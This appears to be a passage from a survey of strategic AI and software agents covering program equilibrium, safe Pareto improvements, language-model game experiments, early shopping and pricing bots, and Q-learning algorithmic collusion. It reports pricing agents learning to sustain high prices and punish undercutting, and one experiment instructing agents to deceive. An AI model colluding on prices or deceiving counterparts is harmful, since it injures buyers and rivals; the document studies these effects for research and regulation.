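All these results assume that each agent knows the other's goal. If one owner in the quantity game secretly sets s at 15, the rival's agent still makes 20 units. The owner's agent makes 27.5, the price falls to 12.5 above cost, and the owner earns about 344 instead of 400. When instructions are secret, each owner does best to ask for plain profit, and both earn 400 again. Owners who compete on price are instead hurt by secrecy, because a rival that cannot see that an agent is mild has no reason to raise its own price, and the extra profit disappears.

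The strategy also fails if the owner can change the instructions after rivals see them. Suppose the owner announces that s is 15, and the rival's agent responds by fixing its output at 15 units. The owner's best move is then to return to a plain profit goal, under which its agent makes 22.5 units and earns about 506 instead of 450. A rival that foresees this will not cut its output.

Even a contract with an outsider may not hold. Schelling imagined a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party has every reason to accept, since it would collect nothing if the house sold at that price. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that buying them all out would cost too much, or with a firm whose business depends on a reputation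 for never renegotiating.

Fershtman and Judd assumed that firms know the incentives of their rivals' managers. They argued that firms seldom change managers' contracts, and that managers who deal with each other repeatedly will learn each other's true incentives. The first reason is weaker for AI agents. An owner can rewrite a prompt in a minute, changing the agent's goal or how far ahead it looks, without rivals finding out. Showing a rival a copy of the prompt proves little, because the agent may be running on a different one. A language model may also fail to follow its prompt, so even an honest owner can't give rivals much assurance by publishing it.

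A rival can run published code to find out what it would do, but the owner can still publish one program and use another. To bind the owner, someone else must hold the published code, run only that version, and refuse to replace it until the deal is done. An online marketplace could do this for its sellers. Otherwise, rivals have to infer an agent's goal from its past behaviour, which takes time, and they have to start again whenever the owner changes the agent.

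### Programs that read each other's code

If owners can commit to code, they can choose both an agent's goal and how it responds to the other agent's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models a game in which each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

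In the coffee shops' pricing game, suppose both owners submit a program that prices high if the other program's text is identical to its own, and prices low otherwise. The texts match, so both shops price high and earn 10. If South's owner submits anything else, North prices low and South can earn at most 6. Neither owner gains by switching, and the shops cooperate even though they play the game only once.

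Tennenholtz also proved a counterpart of the folk theorem, showing that programs of this kind support much the same range of payoffs in a single round as repetition does over many rounds. Like the folk theorem, this result does not determine which of those payoffs the players will reach.

Matching the text exactly is fragile. If South's programmer renames a variable, the two programs still do the same thing, but their texts no longer match, so both shops price low. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) offers a simple fix. The program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it.

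Suppose the small probability is 5 per cent and both shops use such programs, perhaps written by different people. North's program simulates South's, which simulates North's, and so on. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of pricing high without simulating the other program, so the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, and both shops price high. If South submits a program that always prices low, North copies it 95 per cent of the time. South then earns 6 in those cases and 15 in the other 5 per cent, when North prices high. Its average is 6.45, well below the 10 it earns when both price high. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat.

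The repair works less well with more sellers. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that a program that has a 95 per cent chance of simulating each of two others starts 1.9 new simulations on average. Each of those does the same, so the number can grow without limit. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both text matching and simulation by using programs that look for a mathematical proof about how the opponent will behave. These programs can cooperate with differently written ones and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But they belong to a specially designed class, and it is far harder to prove things about an arbitrary program from a hostile owner. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three finishers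 ignored the code and played at random.

### Instructions that leave no principal worse off

Even when owners can commit perfectly, they still have to choose among many possible agreements. Each may expect its own agent to win the coming dispute, and so refuse any compromise. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way round this, the *safe Pareto improvement*. The owners change their agents' instructions so that every owner does at least as well as it would have done under the old ones, however the agents would have played. The owners therefore don't have to predict who would have won. In their version, the agents play as if the payoffs were different from the real ones.

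Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. A sensible second player would never choose this, since swerving always pays more. But the principals can use it. They let their agents play a symbolic round of Chicken and commit in advance to carry out the following actions and payments, depending on the result:

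| Agents' symbolic moves | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | New payoffs | What the principals carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

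Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agents face the same strategic problem as before. For example, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each still dares one time in six, but the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8. No result is worse for either principal than the one it replaces.

The argument depends on the agents playing the two versions in the same way. That is reasonable for an agent that responds only to payoffs, but a language model might respond to a change of wording. The principals must also keep their promises after a result they dislike, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds these improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards. Checking whether a firm made a payment is easier than checking what its agent was told. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses programs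 that renegotiate. If their default moves would lead to a wasteful clash, each program switches to an outcome that is better for both, but only if the other is built to do the same.

### Tests with language models

Language models may make it easier for agents to understand each other, because they can interpret a program or a written policy without an exact match or a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. This is far more robust than text matching, but an error rate of one in eight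 would be expensive if each error started a price war.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ran an experiment that resembles an owner choosing its agent's goal. Agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs under one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where that helps. They then simulated a population in which the more profitable instructions spread. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the instruction to simply maximise payoff took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either of the other two instructions, so a goal other than payoff alone could survive. However, the agents played many rounds and rewrote their programs in between, and the programs made much less use of the rival's code after the first version, so ordinary reciprocity may explain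 much of the cooperation.

Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. In the game, one player either shares a sum equally or takes it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out which choice that player's strategy requires. Of the nine strategies, all seven whose decision depended on the other player scored higher than "always share" and "always take". The winner, which shared only with those who would share with it, scored 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models each agreed with the original judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

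The result depends a good deal on the strategies Glass chose, since only one of the nine would share with a player that always takes. It also depends on the model acting as judge. When two players each share only if the other would, sharing and taking fit their instructions equally well, and the model happened to choose sharing. Firms that relied on such documents would have to trust the model that reads them as well as each other.

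Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of making cooperation serve each player's own interest. They tested six models on four games in which individual and joint interests conflict, and all the models defected in a single round without any of these mechanisms. Mediators and binding contracts with payments between players worked best. A mediator publishes its plan in advance and moves on behalf of the players who delegate to it, so it can cooperate for them if all have delegated and defect if some have not. This provides much of the benefit of program equilibrium without anyone having to read code. Cooperation became more common when Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection for higher individual payoffs. But the rules of the experiment guaranteed that mediators followed their plans and that players paid what they owed, and two rival firms would need a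 court or a platform to enforce this.

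## Software agents that shop, price and bid, from the 1990s to the 2010s

The first agents that traded for ordinary people were much simpler than the programs in the theory. They could not read each other's code, and most followed a rule that can be stated in a sentence or two.

### Kasbah

*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) describes a website at the MIT Media Lab where people created agents to buy and sell goods for them. A seller gave the agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it over time, reaching the lowest acceptable price at the deadline. The seller also chose whether the price fell steadily (a linear curve) or stayed high for longer and then dropped steeply (a quadratic or cubic curve). Buying agents raised their offers over time in the same way.

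In one test, an agent selling a playing card lowered its price from 100 to 50 over nearly four minutes, while a buying agent raised its offer from 70 to 110 over nearly five. After 77 seconds the seller was asking 83 and the buyer was offering 81. Nineteen seconds later the seller asked for 79 and the buyer accepted. The buyer would have paid 83 by then, so the price depended on which agent took its turn first, and the marketplace decided that at random.

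A better-designed buying agent could have exploited the seller, because any agent could ask another for its current price and get a true answer. The seller's replies of 100, 96 and 91, about twenty seconds apart, showed a steady fall, which depended only on time and not on what the buyer did. A buyer with no competition would have done best to wait for the deadline and pay 50. The test had a second buyer, whose rising offer would have met the falling price at about 71, so the first buyer could have saved 8 by waiting until just before then. The agents also took the first acceptable offer even when a better one was available, which disappointed users who knew how the agents worked. Chavez and Maes expected deceitful agents to appear as the technology improved, and suggested that the marketplace might need regulator agents to police them.

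In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report a larger trial in October 1996. They gave 171 visitors from industry three objects each and 50 units of play money, which could go towards a bottle of wine at the end of the day. The visitors created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals, although the organisers added their own agents near the end to distribute leftover goods. Mug buyers who chose the "anxious" setting, a linear price curve, paid about 45 units on average, against about 25 for those who chose the "frugal" setting, a cubic curve. The frugal setting did not clearly reduce the chance of a deal, since frugal buying agents were the most likely to succeed for most of the goods. But people changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times on average, so the results partly reflect their own bargaining.

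The most effective manipulation that day deceived the agents' owners rather than the agents. A participant spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch. Owners hurried to change their watch-buying agents' prices, and the price of watches collapsed until someone corrected the rumour.

### Price wars among short-sighted sellers

Kasbah's agents haggled one to one, but most online shops post a take-it-or-leave-it price. At IBM, Jeffrey Kephart and others studied what would happen when programs set those prices. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) simulated five sellers of an identical product. Each item cost 50 cents to make, and every buyer would pay up to $1. Three quarters of the buyers used a *shopbot*, a program that finds the lowest price, and the rest picked a seller at random.

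The cheapest seller therefore gets 80 per cent of sales, made up of all the shopbot users and a fifth of the others. Each of the other four gets 5 per cent. Suppose each seller's program, or *pricebot*, picks whatever price would earn most if its rivals kept theirs unchanged. The prices then go through a cycle:

1. All five sellers charge $1 and share the market equally, each earning 10 cents for every item sold by anyone.
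2. One seller cuts its price by 0.2 cents, the smallest step allowed. It now has 80 per cent of sales and earns almost 40 cents.
3. The others undercut in turn, and after more than 200 such steps the price is close to 53 cents.
4. Another cut would now leave a margin of about 3 cents on 80 per cent of sales, worth 2.5 cents. Charging $1 to the 5 per cent who don't compare prices earns the same, so the next seller jumps back to $1.
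5. The others follow until only the cheapest seller is left near 53 cents. It can raise its price to just under $1 and still be the cheapest. Another seller then undercuts it, and the price war begins again.

Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. No set of fixed prices is a Nash equilibrium in this market, because some seller can always gain by undercutting the others or by raising its price sharply. In the equilibrium that does exist, each seller draws its price at random from a calculated range. The price wars are more profitable than this equilibrium, because prices are well above 53 cents for much of each cycle.

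| Sellers' method | Combined profit per item sold | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Random equilibrium prices** | about 13 cents | 0 |
| **Short-sighted undercutting** | about 26 cents | 0.35 |
| **Trial and error, ignoring rivals** | about 42 cents | 0.79 |
| **All charge $1** | 50 cents | 1 |

The programs that ignored their rivals earned more than those using either of the other two methods. Each kept moving its price in the same direction by a cent or two until its profit fell, and then reversed. A price war between two such programs is easily interrupted. If one cuts its price but still fails to undercut the other, its profit falls and it starts raising its price, which soon allows the other to charge more too.

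Greenwald and Kephart called this tacit collusion, but the programs neither tracked rivals' prices nor punished price cuts, so nothing stopped a seller that did track them from undercutting the high price. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) tested this in a related market. When one of five such sellers switched to short-sighted undercutting, its profit rose by 78 per cent and the others' fell by 42 per cent. When all five switched, each earned 13 per cent less than before. Sellers who choose their own pricing software therefore face the same dilemma as the two coffee shops.

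Short-sighted sellers also gained by changing their prices faster than their rivals, because they then undercut others more often than they were undercut. Greenwald and Kephart expected sellers to compete to change prices ever faster, until people could no longer set prices themselves.

### Sellers that look ahead

Given these results, Kephart thought price wars might be much more frequent among agents than among people, because agents would shop around more readily, change prices more cheaply, and perhaps need fairly sophisticated languages to collude explicitly. But the IBM group soon found that even the smallest amount of lookahead, with sellers anticipating their rivals' responses, could greatly reduce or eliminate price wars (Tesauro and Kephart, 1998, *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents*).

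The group then had programs learn to look ahead through *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that uses the rewards received to estimate the value of each action in each situation. Here the situation was the rival's current price, and the action was the price the seller set. An action's value included future profits, with a discount factor of 0.5 in Kephart and colleagues' published examples. Their market had two sellers and no production costs. The most that each buyer would pay was spread evenly between $0 and $1, so a monopolist would charge 50 cents.

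Against a short-sighted rival, the learning program undercut as usual until the rival's price fell below about 20 cents, then cut its price at once to about 4 cents. The rival could no longer gain by undercutting, so it returned to 50 cents, and the program undercut it from there. By giving up profit for one period, the program skipped the least profitable part of the cycle. Its average profit was 22 per cent higher than when both sellers were short-sighted, and the rival's rose by almost as much.

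When both sellers learned, one of them ended each price war so early that prices never fell below 44 cents. Together they earned about 97 per cent of what a cartel could have made, against 71 per cent for two short-sighted sellers. No one had told the programs to cooperate, and they exchanged no messages. In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2002), Q-learning also raised profits and reduced or eliminated price wars in three market models.

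These experiments are an early sign of algorithmic tacit collusion, but they do not demonstrate it. The sudden price cut restarted the cycle and did not punish a seller for undercutting, so the high profits do not prove that the programs could deter undercutting. The learning was also unstable. *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots* (Kephart and Tesauro, 2000) found that two identical programs could drift into unequal strategies that never quite settled. Each program also stored its values in a table with an entry for every combination of prices, which became unmanageable with three or more sellers. Later researchers returned to the question with much more computing power.

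### The Trading Agent Competition

The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, matched agents from rival research teams, whereas one team wrote all the programs in the IBM simulations. Each game had eight agents, and each agent had fifteen minutes to arrange trips to Boston for eight clients by buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in 28 simultaneous auctions. An agent scored nothing for a client unless it bought them a flight home and a room for every night.

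Stone, Littman and colleagues, in *ATTac-2000*, describe their winning agent, which delayed most purchases until the last moments. Flight prices were as likely to rise as to fall, so waiting cost nothing on average, and by the end the agent could better estimate hotel prices. It then bid for each room the full amount it would lose without that room. This was often more than $1,000, because one missing night would ruin the whole trip.

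A $1,000 bid was sensible for a single agent. Each hotel had sixteen rooms per night, and the sixteen highest bidders all paid the sixteenth-highest bid. As long as few agents bid $1,000, they paid much less. The agents that bid this way dominated the preliminary rounds, so most teams copied them for the competition. Whenever sixteen such bids arrived for the same hotel and night, each room cost about $1,000, although a client's entire trip was typically worth only $1,100 to $1,400. Many agents ended games with negative scores.

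A supply-chain version of the competition, introduced in 2003, had a similar problem. Six agents bought components, assembled computers and sold them over a simulated year. Suppliers charged half the standard price when all their capacity was free and more as it filled up, so components were never cheaper than on the first day. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, explains that each agent therefore gained by placing enormous orders immediately. When all of them did so, they committed themselves before knowing the year's demand, and in years when demand was low they had to sell surplus computers at a loss.

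Their own agent, the University of Michigan's Deep Maize, blocked the rush. On the first day it asked every supplier for 85,000 units of each component within a month, equal to 170 days of output. No supplier could deliver this, but each reserved capacity while it waited for Deep Maize's answer, which left little for other agents' first-day requests. Deep Maize then accepted only the small part that the supplier could deliver on time. In the second semi-final, the agents in Deep Maize's group made an average profit of $7.0 million, while those in the other group lost an average of $17.5 million.

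Tournament results depend on many other things, including luck with demand, so Estelle and colleagues also ran controlled simulations. Without blocking, each extra agent that rushed to order reduced the group's total profit by about $21 million, but in equilibrium most agents rushed and lost almost $10 million each. With one agent blocking, average profits were $6 million to $7 million. All the agents in these simulations were variants of Deep Maize, so other designs might have reacted differently. Some of the gain probably came from the simulated customers, who would have paid less for computers in a glut.

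The organisers changed the suppliers' pricing rule for 2004, but Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2006) found in *An analysis of the 2004 supply chain management Trading Agent Competition* that early orders still mattered and that a new blocking strategy was pivotal in the finals.

### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

From 2010, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition tested bargaining between two agents. They exchanged offers on several issues at once, such as price and delivery date, and each had only its own preferences to work from. They had three minutes to agree, and if they failed, both usually got nothing.

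HardHeaded, an agent from Delft University of Technology, won in 2011. It conceded slowly and tracked which options its opponent asked for most often. Among offers about equally good for itself, it chose the one that probably suited its opponent best. This way it could make its offers more attractive without conceding much, which a Kasbah agent could not do because it bargained only over price.

In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed that an agent's next offer should depend on the other side's behaviour as well as on the deadline (as recounted in Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*). This makes an agent harder to exploit by waiting. But if two agents each wait for the other to concede, they may run out of time and lose a deal that would have suited both.

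### The $23 million book about flies

Real booksellers were using simple pricing programs by 2000. Kephart and colleagues described one, Books.com, whose program looked up three competitors' prices whenever a customer asked about a book and then slightly undercut the lowest. They warned that if a competitor did the same, each program would need the other's price before it could set its own, and the two could get stuck in an endless loop.

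In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon entered a slower loop, each setting its price from the other's. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague in his biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices for more than a week and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

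If bordeebook's price is P, then profnath's becomes 0.9983P, and bordeebook's next price is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.2684P.

Each round therefore raised the price by about 27 per cent, so after n rounds it was 1.2684ⁿ times its starting level. The price doubled about every three days, and a book that began at $100 would pass $23 million in less than eight weeks. Eisen's figures fit the formula closely. Early in the period he saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that by 6.70, for eight more rounds, gives almost exactly the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

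Each rule made some sense alone. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract orders. It would then have had to buy the book from profnath to fill an order, so it needed a price well above profnath's. Together, the rules kept raising prices because the product of their two ratios was above 1. A product below 1 would have driven prices towards zero. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but neither had one.

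The price became supracompetitive without collusion and probably without profit, since buyers could get a used copy for $35.54 instead of paying millions. Buyers can also manipulate rules this predictable. If a program always undercuts the cheapest copy, a buyer could list a non-existent copy for a dollar and then buy the real one for slightly less.

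## Q-learning pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

The IBM simulations left open whether learning programs could deter each other from undercutting. Economists generally call high prices collusion only when such a deterrent sustains them. To test for one, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of pricing programs compete until their behaviour settled, then forced one program to cut its price and recorded how the other responded.

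### How the programs learn

In the main experiment, two sellers each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices at the same moment. The first seller then sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ its rival's. This is the logit demand model, which economists often fit to real industries. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 1 for customers who buy from neither seller, and the 4 for how readily customers switch when prices differ. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 from each. The programs know none of this. They choose from fifteen equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

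Each program bases its choice on the *state*, which here is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and with fifteen possible prices in each, the program keeps a table of 3,375 values. The value Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges price a in state s and makes the best choices it knows afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one value it has just tested:

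new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for that state. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to everything learned before.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last period. One program's table gives a value of 6.45 for keeping that price and 6.60 for cutting it to 1.62. The program cuts, and earns 0.353 instead of 0.322. But the rival responds to price cuts, so the best value in the new state is only 6.10. The value of cutting becomes

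0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 6.10) ≈ 6.53.

Two more trials like this bring it down to 6.43, and the program then prefers to keep its price at 1.78. It has learned that undercutting is less profitable, although it has no model of its rival.

To fill in the table, a program must sometimes try prices that look bad. In period t, it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest value. Calvano and colleagues set β at 0.000004 in their main experiment. At that rate, every price is random at first, half are random after about 173,000 periods, and one in a hundred is random after 1.15 million. A session ended when both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

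### How high the prices went

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per seller once the programs have settled, πᴺ is the profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly. In 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. Each seller therefore earned about 0.320 per period, 44 per cent more than under competition. When they varied α and β over a grid of 10,000 combinations, Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

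| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| **Two sellers** | 0.85 |
| **Three sellers** | 0.64 |
| **Four sellers** | 0.56 |
| **Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's cost** | 0.71 |
| **Two sellers, large random changes in demand** | 0.70 |
| **Two sellers, 100 possible prices** | 0.70 |
| **One seller enters and leaves at random** | below 0.60 |
| **Two sellers, discount factor of 0.35** | 0.16 |

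The table of values becomes much larger with more sellers, so part of the fall in profit gain is due to poorer learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the profit gain rose to about 0.75.

The last row is a check on the method, because sellers this impatient should fail to collude, and they largely did. The fifteen prices do not include the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next one would by itself produce a profit gain of about 0.12. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore cannot punish rivals, also earned only modest gains.

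### The forced price cut

High prices can also occur because programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. To distinguish this from collusion, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning and made one of them cut its price for a single period. They then returned it to its own strategy and tracked both programs' prices.

Pairs of programs often settled on a price of 1.78. By the demand formula, a seller that cuts to 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78 gains about 0.03 in profit that period. In the next period the rival cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut, and the program that had cut first priced just above it. At those prices each seller earns about 0.25, 0.07 less than before the first cut, so one period of punishment costs the seller more than its cut gained. In most cases prices took five to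 seven periods to climb back.

Across all sessions, the response made the price cut unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time, and the program that cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average. After a small cut, both programs set prices even lower than the cut price in the next period before raising them again, which would be unexpected if they were only drifting back to the prices they had settled on.

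The programs never learned the trigger strategy, in which any price cut is punished forever. Their random price experiments would soon have set off that punishment and left both sellers stuck in it. A strategy in which punishment is temporary can survive such experiments.

### Sellers who move in turn

Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, each responding to its rival's current price. As in the IBM market, a program did not need to store its own past prices.

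When the programs had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a constant high price and punished undercutting. With more prices, they increasingly fell into Edgeworth cycles like those in the IBM simulations. Klein found that average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level. But the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy.

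Calvano and colleagues object that taking turns forces each seller to hold its price while the other moves, which may make coordination easier, and that real software can change a price at any time. Neither turn-taking nor simultaneous pricing exactly describes an online marketplace, but programs reached high prices under both, so the result does not depend on sellers moving simultaneously.

### Would a firm use such a program?

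With settings in the middle of Calvano and colleagues' grid, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, consider this a fundamental problem, and the discount factor makes it worse. At 0.95 per period, profit 100 periods ahead is worth only 0.6 per cent as much as profit today, so a firm that discounts at this rate would give almost no weight to high prices that arrive hundreds of thousands of periods later.

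Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing programs that had learned with different partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. If each period lasts five minutes, that recovery could still take months. Den Boer and colleagues also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market.

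A rival might also exploit the program. Calvano and colleagues calculated that once both programs in the main experiment had settled, switching to the best possible reply to the other program would have raised a seller's profit by only 0.2 per cent on average. But that calculation does not cover the long learning period, and they left open whether a clever rival could take advantage of it. Den Boer and colleagues found that a simple alternative algorithm could outperform Q-learning, which gives a firm a reason to switch. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name slow training and exploitability as the main barriers to using Q-learning programs, and argue that sellers built on language models avoid both.

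Another weakness is that both sellers use the same algorithm. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* criticises the assumption that competitors commit to the same program and start it at the same moment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired a Q-learning seller with a language-model seller. Prices ended 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above when it kept learning, compared with 22 per cent for two patient language-model sellers. However, these runs lasted 1,000 periods, which is very short for a Q-learning program. Rival firms may also buy the same software from one supplier, in which case identical learners would be a realistic assumption.

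### Strategy or learning error

Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that the programs collude at all. In a simplified version with only two prices, they identified the strategies that amounted to reward and punishment, and found that many of the programs that ended at high prices had learned none of them. They showed that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. They also argue that the profit gain can rise for reasons unrelated to collusion. For example, programs that choose all their prices at random have a positive profit gain, because most of the fifteen prices are above the competitive one.

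Small changes to the learning rule can have a large effect on prices. A Q-learning program updates only the value of the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose work den Boer and colleagues summarise, studied programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned and update all those values at once. These programs settled on competitive prices. The study also included programs that updated one value at a time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that these programs explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

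Banchio and Mantegazza offer an explanation of how high prices could arise by accident. As Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, when programs update their estimates only for the price they just charged, their experiments can become correlated. Suppose a program last tried a high price when its rival happened to be charging one too. Its estimate of what the high price earns stays high until it tries that price again. If low prices then earn both programs less than expected at about the same time, they return to the high price together, and the resulting profits confirm their high estimates. Hansen, Misra and Pai found a related effect in another algorithm. When demand was not too noisy, two copies tested the same prices at the same time and so failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

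The fall and recovery in prices is therefore weak evidence by itself. Calvano and colleagues' programs very rarely had a best reply for all 225 states, so some of their responses to an unfamiliar price may have been accidents. The profit figures are stronger evidence. In half the sessions, neither program could have earned more at the prices they had settled on by changing its strategy alone, so undercutting the rival was unprofitable regardless of what had shaped the rival's response.

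The reason for a rival's high price matters to a firm considering better pricing software. If the price is a learning error, a better program can undercut it and take the rival's customers, but if the rival punishes price cuts, a better program will also keep its price high. The simulations show that Q-learning can produce high prices sustained by punishment in a stylised market, given enough time. They are poor evidence that this will happen when firms install such a program.

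### Regret in three periods

If high prices required threats, a regulator could ban algorithms that make threats. Computer scientists have tested this idea using *regret*, which measures how much more a seller could have earned with hindsight.

Suppose a seller and a rival, both with no costs, compete for one sale in each period. They charge whole-number prices, the cheaper one gets the sale, and they split it if their prices are equal. Over three periods, the seller charges 10, 5 and 5, and the rival charges 10, 6 and 6.

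| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller's actual profit** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Profit from always charging 5** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Profit from always charging 9** | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Profit from replacing each 10 with 9** | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

*External regret* is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single price in every period, against the same rival prices. No single price would have earned more than 15, so the seller's external regret is zero. If it had charged 10 in every period, it would have earned 5, and its external regret would have been 10.

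*Swap regret*, also called calibrated regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. If the seller had charged 9 whenever it charged 10, its profit would have risen to 19, so its swap regret is 4. This regret reflects the first period, when the seller matched its rival's high price but could have undercut it.

A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that average external regret per period shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm guarantees the same for swap regret. In the models studied in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), prices become competitive if all sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms. Each seller ends up setting nearly the best price given the others' current prices, so threats of future punishment can't keep prices high.

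### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller uses a learning algorithm. Their main model has two sellers with no costs and prices between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and total demand is the same at any price. The competitive price is close to zero, and a monopolist would charge 1. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price from the same probability distribution in every period, regardless of what the learner does, so it cannot threaten or punish the learner.

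Suppose the second seller picks any price from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, where the learner earns 1/4. A no-regret algorithm must learn to charge this price nearly all the time. The second seller then makes the sale whenever its price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Customers pay 3/8 on average, far above the competitive price, even though one seller chooses its price at random and the other maximises its own profit.

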